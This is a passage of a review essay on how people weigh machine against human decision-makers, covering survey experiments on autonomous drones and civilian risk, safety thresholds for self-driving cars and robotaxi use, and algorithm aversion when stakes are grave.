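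We can roughly check this account against people's guesses. In the sample of 300, each percentage point by which a person's estimates were more favorable to the autonomous drone multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.036. At that rate, closing the average gap of 18 points would multiply the odds by 1.036^18, or about 1.9. This is close to the 2.01 in the main experiment, where stating an equal risk should have closed the gap. But multiplying the odds by 10.24 would take an advantage of about 66 points at the same rate, and Rosendorf and colleagues found that increase with only a modest advantage.

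People's guesses about risk evidently affect their choices much less than stated figures do. A guess is a noisy measure of what someone believes, which weakens its correlation with anything else. People may also have had little confidence in their guesses, while data from previous operations gave them a definite reason to choose one drone. Some of the correlation may exist because people who already dislike autonomous weapons guess higher risks. Even those who guessed roughly equal risks were more likely to choose the pilot.

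Assuming that autonomous weapons will make errors can still be reasonable. Rosendorf and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no technology could yet distinguish lawful from unlawful targets as well as humans can. More recently, GIGA concluded that the autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants in complex urban environments. Rejecting a machine because it makes more fatal errors is not algorithm aversion. The experiment indicates how someone who does so might respond if the machine posed the lower risk to civilians.

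Carpenter's criticism of one-sided scenarios also applies here, since no group read that the autonomous drone was more dangerous. The group that received no risk information partly makes up for this, because people tend to assume that the autonomous drone is more dangerous even when they aren't told so. Telling people that the machine's risk was higher could hardly have lowered support much below 7 percent.

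Concern about accountability seems to have had little to do with people's choices. When people were also told that officers would answer for unlawful deaths, 16 percent chose the autonomous drone, compared with 14 percent otherwise, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 8 of the 216 people who read nothing about risk brought up responsibility in their own words. In another survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 percent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilians killed by the autonomous drone, and 55 percent said the same about moral responsibility. But people who thought so were no less likely to choose it. The sentence about officers may have been too weak to reassure anyone, so these results don't rule out an effect from a stronger assurance, such as a law that made commanders liable for every mistake.

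### Whether a machine wrongs the people it kills

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object whatever the risk figures, because they believe that being killed by a machine violates the victim's human dignity. They argue that a person deserves to be treated as a unique human being and never as a mere object, and that a program that matches people to a target profile treats them as data points. Frank Sauer, a scholar of international security, argues that this matters to the person dying because the machine does not understand what taking a life means.

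A soldier can decide not to shoot a legitimate target, and the victim can appeal to the soldier's humanity. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that an autonomous weapon removes this possibility because its programming has settled the result in advance. This objection is to how the decision is made, so reducing mistakes would not answer it.

Critics reply that the victim may not care whether a human or a machine fires the missile. They add that human soldiers often show far less compassion than defenders of the dignity argument claim, and that these defenders rarely explain what they mean by "dignity". The consequentialist reply, which is closest to the drone experiment, is that even if automated killing is undignified, a lower risk of killing civilians outweighs the indignity.

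If a large enough reduction in deaths can outweigh the wrong of handing a killing to a machine, we could in principle ask how many deaths avoiding that wrong is worth. Otherwise, the preference for a human is noncompensatory, meaning that no reduction in risk will ever be enough. Civilians whom the drone would have spared would then die so that a human could choose the target, and it is hard to see how their own dignity benefits. A defender might answer that deliberately handing a killing to a machine is worse than accepting a higher risk of accident. Surveys can't settle that dispute, but they can show how many people seem to hold such a view, and how firmly.

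A month after the experiment, Rosendorf and colleagues surveyed 836 of the participants again, measuring their concern for dignity with three questions. Participants rated how much they agreed that even terrorists deserve dignified treatment and that only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. They also read about a government considering an autonomous machine for executing prisoners, and said whether using it would violate the prisoners' dignity more seriously. Those with higher average scores were more likely to have chosen the remote-controlled drone.

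This result supports the dignity objection less than it appears to. Agreeing that "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans" is nearly the same as preferring the pilot, so the two answers were almost certain to be related. The relationship also disappeared when the researchers weighted the sample. Among people who had read that the autonomous drone was safer, concern for dignity did not significantly predict their choice. Many who cared about dignity apparently set that concern aside when choosing the pilot would put more civilians at risk, though a test within groups of this size could have missed a moderate relationship.

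When the survey asked 1,037 people directly about the two drones, 71 percent saw no difference in dignity between being killed by one or the other. But 41 percent thought being killed by the program was less ethical, and those people were more likely to choose the pilot. Among participants in the main experiment who got no risk information, nobody used the word "dignity" to explain their choice, but some said that humans have compassion and computers don't, or that killing "needs to be done by human hands." So some people do object morally to machine killing, though few seem to think of it in terms of the victim's dignity.

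It also looks much less common in these explanations than in the Ipsos poll, where two-thirds of opponents agreed with the statement about a moral line. Part of the difference is probably due to how the questions were asked. Ipsos asked opponents about particular concerns, while Rosendorf and colleagues let people write whatever came to mind. A person who writes about mistakes may also agree, when asked, that machines should not be allowed to kill.

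### Moral conviction about outcomes

People with a strong moral objection to autonomous weapons may still be open to evidence about them. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) separate whether a person holds their view as a moral conviction from whether the view concerns the weapons' inherent characteristics or the outcomes of using them. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds of reasoning.

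People choosing between a drone flown by a pilot and one controlled by a program may respond differently to evidence about civilian risk, depending on their moral convictions. Someone with a moral conviction that machines must not kill should keep the pilot whatever the risks. Someone with an equally strong conviction about protecting civilians should demand whichever makes fewer mistakes. Someone who merely finds machine killing distasteful might keep the pilot if the risks are equal but accept the program if it is slightly safer. Someone with no moral conviction either way might want whichever drone works better.

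Horowitz and Maxey tested the framework in two surveys from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large study of American voters. They found that moral conviction was common, that opponents had varied reasons, and that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. The strength of people's moral language is therefore a poor guide to how they would respond to evidence about performance. Some of the 62 percent who chose a modestly safer autonomous drone may have done so out of moral conviction.

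### Other countries

The choice data so far come only from Americans, who read a story about insurgents many of them would regard as terrorists. *Mind over Metal* (2026), by Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Anja Dahlmann, reports a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The experiment varied the information about targeting risks and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people responded similarly to the risk information in all four countries. The enemy's identity had no significant effect, so the shift towards autonomous weapons in the American study probably did not depend on the Boko Haram setting.

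Respondents in China were more supportive overall than those elsewhere. Earlier polling had not shown the same pattern. In the figures that accompany Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 32 percent of respondents in China supported using these weapons and 60 percent opposed it, compared with 36 and 46 percent in Brazil and 24 and 52 percent in the United States. Ipsos did not state any risks in its question. Initial support may therefore depend on the country and the question, even where evidence of greater accuracy shifts opinion in much the same way.

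The American figure of 24 percent is also more than three times the 7 percent who chose the autonomous drone when Rosendorf and colleagues did not state a risk. This is probably because Ipsos asked whether people supported using autonomous weapons at all, and many supporters could still prefer a pilot when one is available.

For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026 across nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. They asked about six military uses of AI, which differed in whether the AI helped to kill and how much it decided by itself. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. People who believed in principle that machines should never make life-and-death decisions were especially likely to oppose it. Across all six uses, however, the best predictor of support was the belief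 that AI in general is beneficial.

Jungherr and colleagues did not vary the results of using each system, and they say that they did not study opposition that depends on outcomes, so their findings are not clear evidence against the drone experiments. Their respondents had to rely on their own expectations of the results, as Rosendorf and colleagues' did when they read nothing about risk. If people who see AI as beneficial also expect military AI to work better, the importance of general attitudes would be consistent with people opposing military AI partly because they assume it will make errors. The survey can't confirm this, because people may like AI for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

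### Comparing autonomy with other hated weapons

People can still dislike a weapon when shown evidence that it would kill fewer people. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, asked 1,046 Americans about US strikes on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory during a conflict with Japan. Each person saw ten pairs of strikes, rated them and chose between them. The researchers randomly varied the country, the weapon, the chance of success (65 or 95 percent) and whether the strike would kill "some," "many" or "a massive amount of" people. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects people's judgments.

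Casualties mattered most overall, but the type of weapon mattered too. In the statistical model, approval of a conventional strike on a Russian factory with a 65 percent chance of success is 2.90 on a scale from 1 to 5 if it kills "some" people and 2.18 if it kills "a massive amount." For strikes with the same chance of success that kill "some" people, approval is 2.07 with chemical weapons, 2.00 with biological weapons and 1.78 with nuclear weapons. The deadliest conventional strike therefore has higher estimated approval than the least deadly strike with any of these three weapons.

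They were more forgiving of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs. A cluster strike that kills "some" people scores 2.67, above the 2.54 for a conventional strike that kills "many," so in this case one step up in casualties outweighs the dislike of the weapon.

Allison and colleagues included cyber, conventional, cluster, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but left autonomous ones to future research, so their results can't be used to estimate how many lives people would give up to avoid an autonomous weapon. Adding one to the list would not be enough, because the study described deaths as "some," "many" and "a massive amount," which have no fixed ratio to each other. If a study stated the number of deaths, researchers could divide the approval lost through autonomy by the approval lost through each additional death. For instance, if autonomy lowered approval by 0.2 points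 and every 10 additional deaths lowered it by 0.1, the average person would be treating autonomy as equivalent to 20 deaths.

In Rosendorf and colleagues' experiment, nearly half of people would give up the human pilot for a modest reduction in risk, while a third would not do so even for a large one. A conjoint study that reported a single average exchange rate would place the public somewhere between these two groups, and that average could describe almost nobody.

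## How much safer a self-driving car must be before people will ride

A passenger in a self-driving car takes the risk personally and can usually travel another way, whereas people choosing between two drones are deciding on a risk to strangers. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 4,566 Americans across three studies how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. Most wanted it to be far safer than the average driver. But they also set a high standard for human drivers, so only part of their threshold reflects an objection to the machine.

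### The lowest acceptable safety

Study 1 used a nationally representative sample of 1,745 people from the polling company YouGov. About half imagined that the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft had begun offering self-driving cars, and the rest imagined that the companies had begun calculating a safety level for each human driver. Everyone then used a slider from 0 to 100 to fill in the X in a statement that they would ride with a car, or a driver, that "at minimum, drove X% more safely than the average human." Under the instructions, a car 10 percent safer would avoid 10 percent of the accidents that average drivers have, and one 100 percent safer would avoid them all.

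In one survey, respondents used a slider to show how safe a self-driving car must be before they would ride in it. Only 11 percent would ride in a car that was 10 percent safer than the average driver. The slider started at the average driver's level of safety, so respondents could not accept a more dangerous car. To refuse to ride at all, they had to demand a car that never had an accident.

People were more willing to ride with a human than with an equally safe machine when both were 75 or 90 percent safer than average. At 50 percent, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant. At 10 percent, slightly more people accepted the machine than the human. Shariff and colleagues suspect these were enthusiasts who would try a self-driving car whatever its record. In Study 2, 896 people gave the minimum rank among US drivers that they would accept. Nineteen would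 ride in a self-driving car ranked at the very bottom, but only one would ride with a human driver that bad.

### Comparing the car with oneself

Participants in Study 1 also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66 percent. This is an example of the better-than-average effect, the tendency of most people to rate themselves above average at common tasks. Most drivers could have fewer accidents than average if a few terrible drivers have a great many, but only half of drivers can rank in the safer half. In Study 2, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76 percent of US drivers.

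Someone who thinks this highly of their own driving has a reason to refuse a car slightly safer than the average driver, even if they have no objection to machines. Suppose that average drivers have 100 accidents over some distance, and that a woman would ride only in a car that had 25 or fewer. By the conversion formula for thresholds, she would accept up to 3 extra accidents from human driving for each accident the car would have. But if, like the median respondent, she believes that she would have only 34 accidents over that distance, she thinks that driving herself would add 9 accidents, or 0.36 for each of the car's. If she actually drives like the average driver, she would add 75, including 66 that she did not knowingly accept.

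A passenger who trusts only their own driving will be strict with both a self-driving car and a hired human driver, so comparing the thresholds for the two should remove most of this problem. Study 3 made this comparison with 1,925 people recruited through Mechanical Turk in May 2018. On average, they wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79 percent of US drivers and a hired human driver to be safer than 68 percent.

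Half the participants read about the better-than-average effect before answering, with driving as one of the examples. On average, they rated themselves 12 points lower than the other participants did. They also demanded less of human drivers, but not significantly less of self-driving cars. The table gives average ranks, where 80 means safer than 80 percent of drivers. The thresholds are estimates calculated from the overall averages and test statistics, assuming equal group sizes.

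| What participants read | Own driving | Demanded of a human driver | Demanded of a self-driving car | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the effect | 73 | 72 | 80 | 8 |
| Most people overrate their driving | 61 | 64 | 78 | 14 |

People who read nothing wanted a hired driver to be about as safe as they believed themselves to be. They wanted a self-driving car to rank 30 points above the middle driver, and a human driver to rank 22 points above. They therefore required about 8 points more of the car than of a human, roughly a quarter of the 30 points.

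The penalty grew to 14 points among people who had read about the effect, because they lowered their demands on humans by 8 points and on the machine by only about 2. The data are compatible with a drop of up to about 5 points for the machine, so reading about the effect may have slightly lowered demands there too. Even so, people don't seem to set their standard for a self-driving car mainly by looking at their own driving. Shariff and colleagues found in Study 1 that people who rated themselves more highly demanded more from the car, but they concede after Study 3 that one may not cause the other. Some people may simply have moved both sliders far to the right.

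Study 2 offers some support for this reading. People who ranked themselves above the 90th percentile of drivers were much less willing than others to ride with a human driver at that level (odds ratio about 0.14). The gap was smaller for a self-driving car at the same level (odds ratio 0.58). Study 1 showed no clear difference of this kind.

Part of the remaining penalty may come from betrayal aversion, a particular dislike of harm from something meant to protect people. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff in which people chose a vaccine with a 2 percent chance of not working over one with a 1 percent chance of not working and a 0.01 percent chance of causing harm. Per 10,000 people, that choice leaves 100 more unprotected to spare one from harm by the vaccine. Companies that promote self-driving cars as a way to save lives, a promise ordinary taxi drivers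 don't make, may invite the same reaction when a car kills someone.

### The same safety in different words

A car that halves the risk of driving can sound like a great improvement or hardly any, depending on how the outcome is described. The table describes one such car using the lifetime risk from Study 2's instructions and the roughly 37,000 US road deaths in 2018. It assumes that the car replaces all human driving and halves both accidents and deaths.

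| Wording | Human driving | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents eliminated | 0% | 50% |
| Lifetime risk of dying in a crash | 1 in 600 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Lifetime chance of not dying in a crash | 99.83% | 99.92% |
| US deaths per year | 37,000 | 18,500 |
| US lives saved per year | 0 | 18,500 |

People may be impressed to read that a self-driving car eliminates half of all accidents, but wonder why they should bother with one if they read instead that it raises their chance of avoiding a fatal crash by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Shariff and colleagues suggest that such a rare event may matter less to passengers than an easier commute.

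The table doesn't include a rank because rank depends on how risk is spread among drivers, which the other figures don't show. If risk fell evenly from the worst driver to the best, who never crashes, a driver at the 68th percentile would be about 50 percent more likely to cause a death than one at the 79th. If the worst tenth of drivers caused nearly all the deaths and the rest were equally safe, those two drivers would carry the same risk. The 11-point gap in Study 3 could therefore mean about one extra death for every two the machine would cause, or no extra deaths.

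Study 2 described safety in two different ways. Its instructions explained that a car 50 percent safer than the average human would cut the lifetime risk of dying in a crash from 1 in 600 to 1 in 1,200, but participants answered by choosing the percentage of US drivers the car would have to be safer than. Participants who wanted their risk halved might well have set the slider to 50, which on that scale meant a car no safer than the median driver. The far end of the scale was labeled "Only if it were 100% safe," although a car could be safer than every US driver and still crash.

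Shariff and colleagues switched from the percentage of accidents to ranks because they thought many people in Study 1 had found the percentage confusing and treated it as a rank. They also changed the rest of the question, so we can't tell from the two studies how much the wording matters. Measuring that would take an experiment in which different people read differently worded descriptions of the same car.

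### Four to five times as safe

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) showed 499 people in Tianjin, China, a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, rather than asking them to name a threshold. Half the participants judged these as risks of human driving and half as risks of self-driving. They rated each risk "never accept," "hard to accept," "easy to accept" or "fully accept," and the researchers counted the last two as acceptance.

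Acceptance fell roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of the risk rose. If *r* is the risk, the share of people who accept it is about

*a* - *b* log₁₀ *r*,

where *a* is higher for human driving than for self-driving. The researchers looked for the two risks that the same share of people would accept, one for each kind of vehicle. If *b* is the same for both, the human risk divided by the machine risk is

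10^((*a*(human) - *a*(machine)) / *b*).

This ratio averaged 4.7 for deaths in China. Liu and two other colleagues later reported a ratio of 5.5 for South Korea in *Self-driving vehicles against human drivers*. For injuries, the ratios were 2.4 in China and 4.0 in South Korea, and for property damage they were 3.5 in both countries.

Under the formula, even a modest dislike of the machine can produce a large ratio if people respond weakly to the risk figures. Suppose, with invented figures, that acceptance at any given risk is 13 percentage points lower for self-driving than for human driving, and that a tenfold rise in risk lowers acceptance by 20 points. The ratio is then 10^(13/20), or about 4.5. If a tenfold rise lowered acceptance by 40 points instead, the same dislike would give a ratio of about 2.1. Each participant judged only one kind of vehicle, and risks like one in a million are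 hard to judge without a comparison, which may have weakened their response to the figures. The number of extra deaths people would really accept to keep human drivers may therefore be well below the 3 to 4 per machine-caused death that "four to five times as safe" implies.

In a more direct check from the later research, South Korean students rated their willingness to ride in a taxi from 1 to 10. They averaged 6.1 for a taxi with an ordinary human driver and 4.6 for a self-driving taxi that was just as safe. Another group rated a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe and averaged 5.6, which was not significantly different from the rating for the human-driven taxi. The researchers take this as confirmation that self-driving cars need to be four to five times as safe. But they did not test a taxi that was two or three times as safe, which might have scored as well. With 120 people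 rating the safer taxi, they could also have missed a real difference between it and the human-driven one.

Greater safety raised trust in the self-driving taxi to the level of the human-driven one but did not remove fear. Fear and dread averaged 6.4 for a self-driving taxi as safe as a human driver, 5.4 for one five times as safe, and 3.5 for the human driver. Fear accounted for more of the difference in willingness to ride than distrust did, but only distrust helped explain whether people judged the risk acceptable. A passenger may believe the safety figures and consider the risk reasonable, yet still not want to ride.

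### Letting the cars on the road

Someone who would never ride in a self-driving car might still be glad if other people did. The better-than-average effect gives drivers a reason to feel this way, since a driver who thinks most others are worse should want a machine to replace the others first. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) points out that researchers usually ask how risky people find the machines, but seldom ask how risky they find the human drivers around them.

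*Death by automation* (Huang, van Cranenburgh and Chorus, 2020) measured what people would want as policy. The 412 participants, recruited in The Hague and Delft in 2018, chose between government plans for 2045, when about half of Dutch traffic would be self-driving. Each plan listed how much travel times would fall and how many people would die each year because of human-driven cars, technical failures of self-driving cars, and hacking or other deliberate misuse of self-driving cars. Participants made six choices, each among three plans.

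One group first read the actual figures at the time, 600 road deaths a year from human-driven cars and none from self-driving ones. In their choices, a death from technical failure counted as much as 1.54 deaths from human driving, and a death from deliberate misuse as much as 2.22. So they would accept about half an extra death to avoid each death from technical failure, far fewer than the three or four implied by the Chinese and South Korean ratios. Based on the estimated weights, they would also accept about 35 more deaths a year from human driving in exchange for a 10 percent cut in average travel time.

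The other group chose between the same plans after reading an expert's forecast in which self-driving cars already caused 100 or more deaths a year. For them, a death from technical failure counted as much as 1.12 deaths from human driving, which is not significantly more than one. A death from misuse still counted as much as 1.71. Since the plans were the same, the difference between the groups is an effect of how the outcomes were framed. The first few deaths of a new kind may be more noticeable against a baseline of zero than the same number added to a hundred. Huang and colleagues conclude that the penalty may shrink as self-driving cars kill more people.

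The result is less certain than the comparison suggests. About 41 percent of the second group said they had not considered the forecast, and the forecasts also lowered the number of human-caused deaths. An earlier Dutch experiment by Overakker, which also used policy choices, put the weight of a death from a software bug at about four. So asking about policy doesn't reliably produce a small penalty.

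A strict standard for allowing the cars could cost many lives if the cars improve with use. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, model US road deaths under different assumptions about how quickly the cars spread, how much they increase travel, how safe they are at first and later, and whether older ones can receive improvements. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the 500 futures they examined:

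- Cars 10 percent safer than the average human go on sale in 2020. They become about 90 percent safer by 2035 and account for 80 percent of miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070.
- Regulators keep the cars off the market until they are nearly perfect, in 2040. Buyers then take them up faster, and they reach 80 percent of miles in 30 years. They save 580,000 lives by 2070.

In this comparison, waiting therefore leads to 520,000 more deaths. Early introduction also saved more lives in most of the other futures in the short term, and in all of them in the long term. The estimate assumes that the cars learn from the miles they drive, so that a ban slows their progress, and that early crashes don't turn the public against them. Kalra, whose spouse co-founded a self-driving start-up, acknowledged that a major backlash could stop the industry and cause the greatest loss of life.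 For this reason, Kalra thought the right time was probably between "just better than average" and nearly perfect.

The 520,000 deaths would result from a rule that applied to everyone. A person who won't ride gives up only the added safety on their own trips, unless so many others refuse that the cars can't gain experience. Few of the people who told researchers they wanted a much safer car probably had such a figure in mind.

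Evidence from cities with robotaxis suggests that people object to more than the cars' death rate. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) covers public comments sent to California's regulator about paid robotaxi rides in San Francisco. Commenters saw the cars as a threat to public safety because they behaved erratically, broke traffic rules and got in the way of other road users. People who write to a regulator are not typical of the public, and unlike passengers, they had not chosen to be near the cars. Some of their complaints, such as a car blocking an emergency vehicle, would not appear in a count of the car's own crashes.

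### Who rides in 2026

People's standards for human drivers gave reason to doubt that they would stick to their stated thresholds. The participants in Study 3 who had read nothing about overrating their driving wanted a hired human driver to be at about the 72nd percentile. Only 28 percent of drivers would meet that standard, yet passengers get into taxis without asking about the driver's record. The Chinese participants in the risk survey were even stricter, and half of them accepted human driving only if its death rate were about one-ninetieth of the actual rate.

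By 2026, people in several American cities could actually choose whether to ride in a self-driving car. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that the service had opened to the public in 14 cities by September, after tens of thousands of people signed up in the three newest. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the regulator counted 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day.

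This many rides is compatible with the surveys, even though 73 percent of Americans in an April 2018 American Automobile Association poll were too afraid to use such a service. Even if every ride had carried a different customer, the customers would make up only about 4 percent of California's 39 million people, and many must have ridden more than once. The share is higher in the parts of the state that Waymo serves, but the 11 percent in Study 1 who would have accepted a car only 10 percent safer than average could still account for that many riders. Passengers may also believe that Waymo's cars are much safer than that, and could then ride without relaxing a strict threshold.

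Some evidence suggests that people use robotaxis regularly, which is harder to explain by curiosity. *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders* (Popa, 2026) describes an invitation-only plan in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix that offers priority matching and free cancellations. In Los Angeles, human ride-hailing drivers have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived, according to an analysis reported in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). Passengers switching to robotaxis could explain this, but so could a fall in overall demand or an increase in drivers.

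People may also ride for the price, the privacy or the novelty, so a ride reflects more than a judgment about safety. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. The division contains other businesses and pays for development, so these figures don't show whether fares cover the cost of a trip. If fares don't cover it, low prices may be attracting passengers who would otherwise prefer a human driver. But someone who gives up a human driver to save a few dollars can't object very strongly to the machine.

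Surveys that compare riders with non-riders can't easily show whether riding changes people's minds, because people who already trust the cars are more likely to try them. Shariff and colleagues mention many anecdotes of nervous passengers who quickly became comfortable, and even too trusting. If fear keeps people out of a car whose safety figures they accept, a few uneventful trips might reassure them more than a better crash rate would. Researchers could test this by offering free rides to a random half of a group of non-riders, then asking both halves how safe a self-driving car would have to be for them to ride in it.

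## A 70 percent algorithm against a 60 percent expert

People lose nothing by exaggerating when they tell a survey that a self-driving car must be far safer than average. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) gave participants a small financial stake in their choice. 143 students at a German university played a businessperson who assigns a service either to an algorithm that succeeds 70 percent of the time or to human experts who succeed 60 percent of the time. Participants earned a bonus if the service succeeded. The odds and bonus were the same for everyone, but some were running a hospital and others a dating site. Just under 40 percent chose the experts overall, and the share was higher when the stakes were grave.

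### Six services with the same odds

Each participant read about one of six services, rated from 0 to 10 how serious the situation was for customers, and then chose who should provide the service. For three of the services, a failure could lead to a death or a long prison sentence. For the other three, the worst result was a poor date, an unpleasant meal or the wrong clothes for the weather.

| Service | Average gravity rating | Chose the human experts | Share |
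|---|---|---|---|
| Driving passengers | 8.9 | 12 of 25 | 48% |
| Reading brain scans | 9.4 | 11 of 24 | 46% |
| Analyzing criminal case files | 8.7 | 12 of 22 | 55% |
| *All grave services* | 9.0 | 35 of 71 | 49% |
| Matching people for dates | 6.3 | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| Choosing recipes for meal boxes | 7.9 | 9 of 23 | 39% |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.5 | 6 of 25 | 24% |
| *All trivial services* | 6.5 | 21 of 72 | 29% |

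Graver stakes therefore raised the share choosing the experts by 20 percentage points (*p* = .014), but the sample was small, and the true difference could be anywhere from about 4 to 36 points. Filiz and colleagues had expected people to consider a grave decision more carefully, notice that the algorithm succeeded more often (70 percent against 60), and choose it. They call the result a tragedy because people rejected the better option most often where failure does the most harm.

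### What the experts cost

Participants received €2 for attending and another €4 if their service succeeded. The expected bonus was €2.80 with the algorithm and €2.40 with the experts, so choosing the experts cost 40 cents on average.

In 100 grave cases, the experts would fail 40 times and the algorithm 30 times, so always choosing the experts would mean 10 extra failures, a third more than with the algorithm. About half the participants chose the experts in grave cases, so 100 grave decisions by similar people would produce about 5 extra failures, compared with about 3 for 100 trivial decisions.

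In Bigman and Gray's surgery choice, keeping the doctor meant a far larger increase in failures, 4 extra for every machine failure, and 28 percent still did so. We can't tell how many of Filiz's participants would have accepted an increase that large, because they all saw the same 10-point gap. No group saw equal success rates, so we also can't tell whether participants would prefer the expert or the algorithm if both performed equally well.

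These failures are also hard to convert into deaths. An earlier version of the paper, *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion*, includes the wording that participants read. The manager of the transport company has 100,000 passengers, and the task succeeds if all of them arrive safely. A 70 percent success rate therefore means a 30 percent chance that at least one passenger does not. If accidents happen independently, the algorithm would average -ln(0.7), or 0.36, accidents per 100,000 passengers, compared with -ln(0.6), or 0.51, for human drivers. Choosing the drivers would add about 0.15 accidents. Few of these need be fatal, since the text mentions a death only as an extreme case. But a participant who skimmed the definition might have thought that 30,000 passengers would be harmed.

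Success also meant something different in each story. The law firm succeeded if its clients' sentences were below the national average, and the dating site succeeded if its app got a better rating. The 10-point advantage is the same across all six stories only in terms of the bonus.

### Was it the gravity?

Nobody's scan depended on the students' choices. To decide the bonus, they drew a card from a pack of ten, with seven winning cards if they had chosen the algorithm and six if they had chosen the experts. Nobody who could see the cards had reason to doubt the odds of being paid, which removed a problem that affects most of these studies. Participants could still doubt that a computer would read scans better than doctors, and answer as they would if they really ran a hospital. Someone who cared only about the money would have ignored the story and chosen the algorithm. Many evidently did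 not, but it is easy to give up 40 cents to express a view about doctors, and people might choose differently if patients' lives depended on it.

The services also differ in ways other than gravity. Computers have produced weather forecasts for decades, but few people had been in a driverless car when the experiment took place in November 2020. Filiz and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations by comparing all ten ways of dividing the six services into two groups of three. The division by gravity gave the largest difference. The second largest (*p* = .056) came from separating services that firms already often automate from those they don't. But even if the services differed for reasons unrelated to gravity, the division by gravity would have a one in ten chance of giving the largest difference.

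Each extra point of gravity in participants' own ratings lowered the probability of choosing the algorithm by about 3.9 percentage points. The grave services scored about 2.5 points higher on average, which at that rate accounts for only about 10 of the 20 percentage points between the groups. Gravity may account for more than that, because ratings are a rough measure of how serious something feels, but other causes may also contribute.

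The researchers later acknowledged this weakness and ran a cleaner experiment, reported in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision* (Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2026). All 150 students read about the same business decision, which they could leave to a management consultant who succeeds in 60 cases out of 100 or a computer program that succeeds in 70. For half of them the decision hardly mattered to the company, and for the other half a failure threatened its survival. When little was at stake, 17 percent chose the consultant, compared with 31 percent when the company might collapse (*p* = .056).

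That is weak evidence that higher stakes alone change people's choices, and the high stakes here were a company's collapse rather than a death. The difference was larger among the 99 business students, 12 percent of whom chose the consultant when little was at stake and 36 percent when a lot was. The researchers suggest this may be because business students knew this kind of decision better. Subtracting them from the totals leaves 51 other students, whose answers went the other way: 7 of 23 chose the consultant when little was at stake, and 6 of 28 when a lot was. These groups are too small to prove anything on their own, but they are a reason not to rely on the business students' result.

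### How many errors people will tolerate

Success rates of 60 and 70 percent both fall far short of the standards people set in surveys. Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, surveyed a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany. Interviewers asked them, for instance, to imagine 100 offenders at risk of committing another crime, estimate how many a computer program would wrongly judge safe, and say how many such mistakes would be acceptable at most. People expected roughly 20 to 30 errors per 100 and were willing to accept only 5 to 7.

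Many people expected algorithms to make fewer errors than they do. Rebitschek and colleagues converted each person's estimates of missed cases and false alarms into a standard measure of accuracy, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfection. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, scores 0.68. Sixty-one percent of people overestimated its accuracy and 25 percent underestimated it. For the German credit agency Schufa, which reports a score of 0.81, 46 percent overestimated and 33 percent underestimated, and the average estimate was almost exactly right. So the claim that most people underestimate algorithms' errors holds for reoffending but not for credit scoring, where those who did were the largest group but not a majority.

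For three other questions, half the sample judged algorithms and half judged human experts.

| What the algorithm or expert judges | Errors expected | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a job applicant is suitable | Algorithm overlooks 4.6 fewer suitable applicants per 100 | Fewer from the algorithm |
| Whether an offender will reoffend | No meaningful difference | Little difference, though perhaps fewer false alarms from the algorithm |
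| Whether an insured person lives healthily | Algorithm makes 1 to 2 more errors per 100 | No clear difference |

Across the three cases, people expected about as many errors from algorithms as from experts, unlike the Americans who guessed that an autonomous drone would be much worse than a pilot at recognizing civilians. They were clearly stricter with the algorithm only in hiring, where they also thought it was better at spotting good candidates. Mostly, they were intolerant of errors whether an algorithm or an expert made them, much as Shariff and colleagues' participants wanted a hired driver to be far better than average too.

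The penalty for being a machine was also numerically small. People over 29 accepted about 1 or 2 more errors per 100 from experts than from algorithms. Someone who tolerates 7 errors per 100 from an expert and 5 from an algorithm has an *f* of 5/7, so they would accept up to 0.4 extra errors from the expert for each one the algorithm makes. People under 29 accepted about 4 more errors per 100 from algorithms than from experts. Filiz's students averaged 23.5 years old, so an older group might have chosen the experts more often.

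But we can't infer from a tolerance of 5 errors per 100 what people do when they must choose among deciders that all make 30 or more. They may go by something other than the average error rate.

### Preferring a chance of being exactly right

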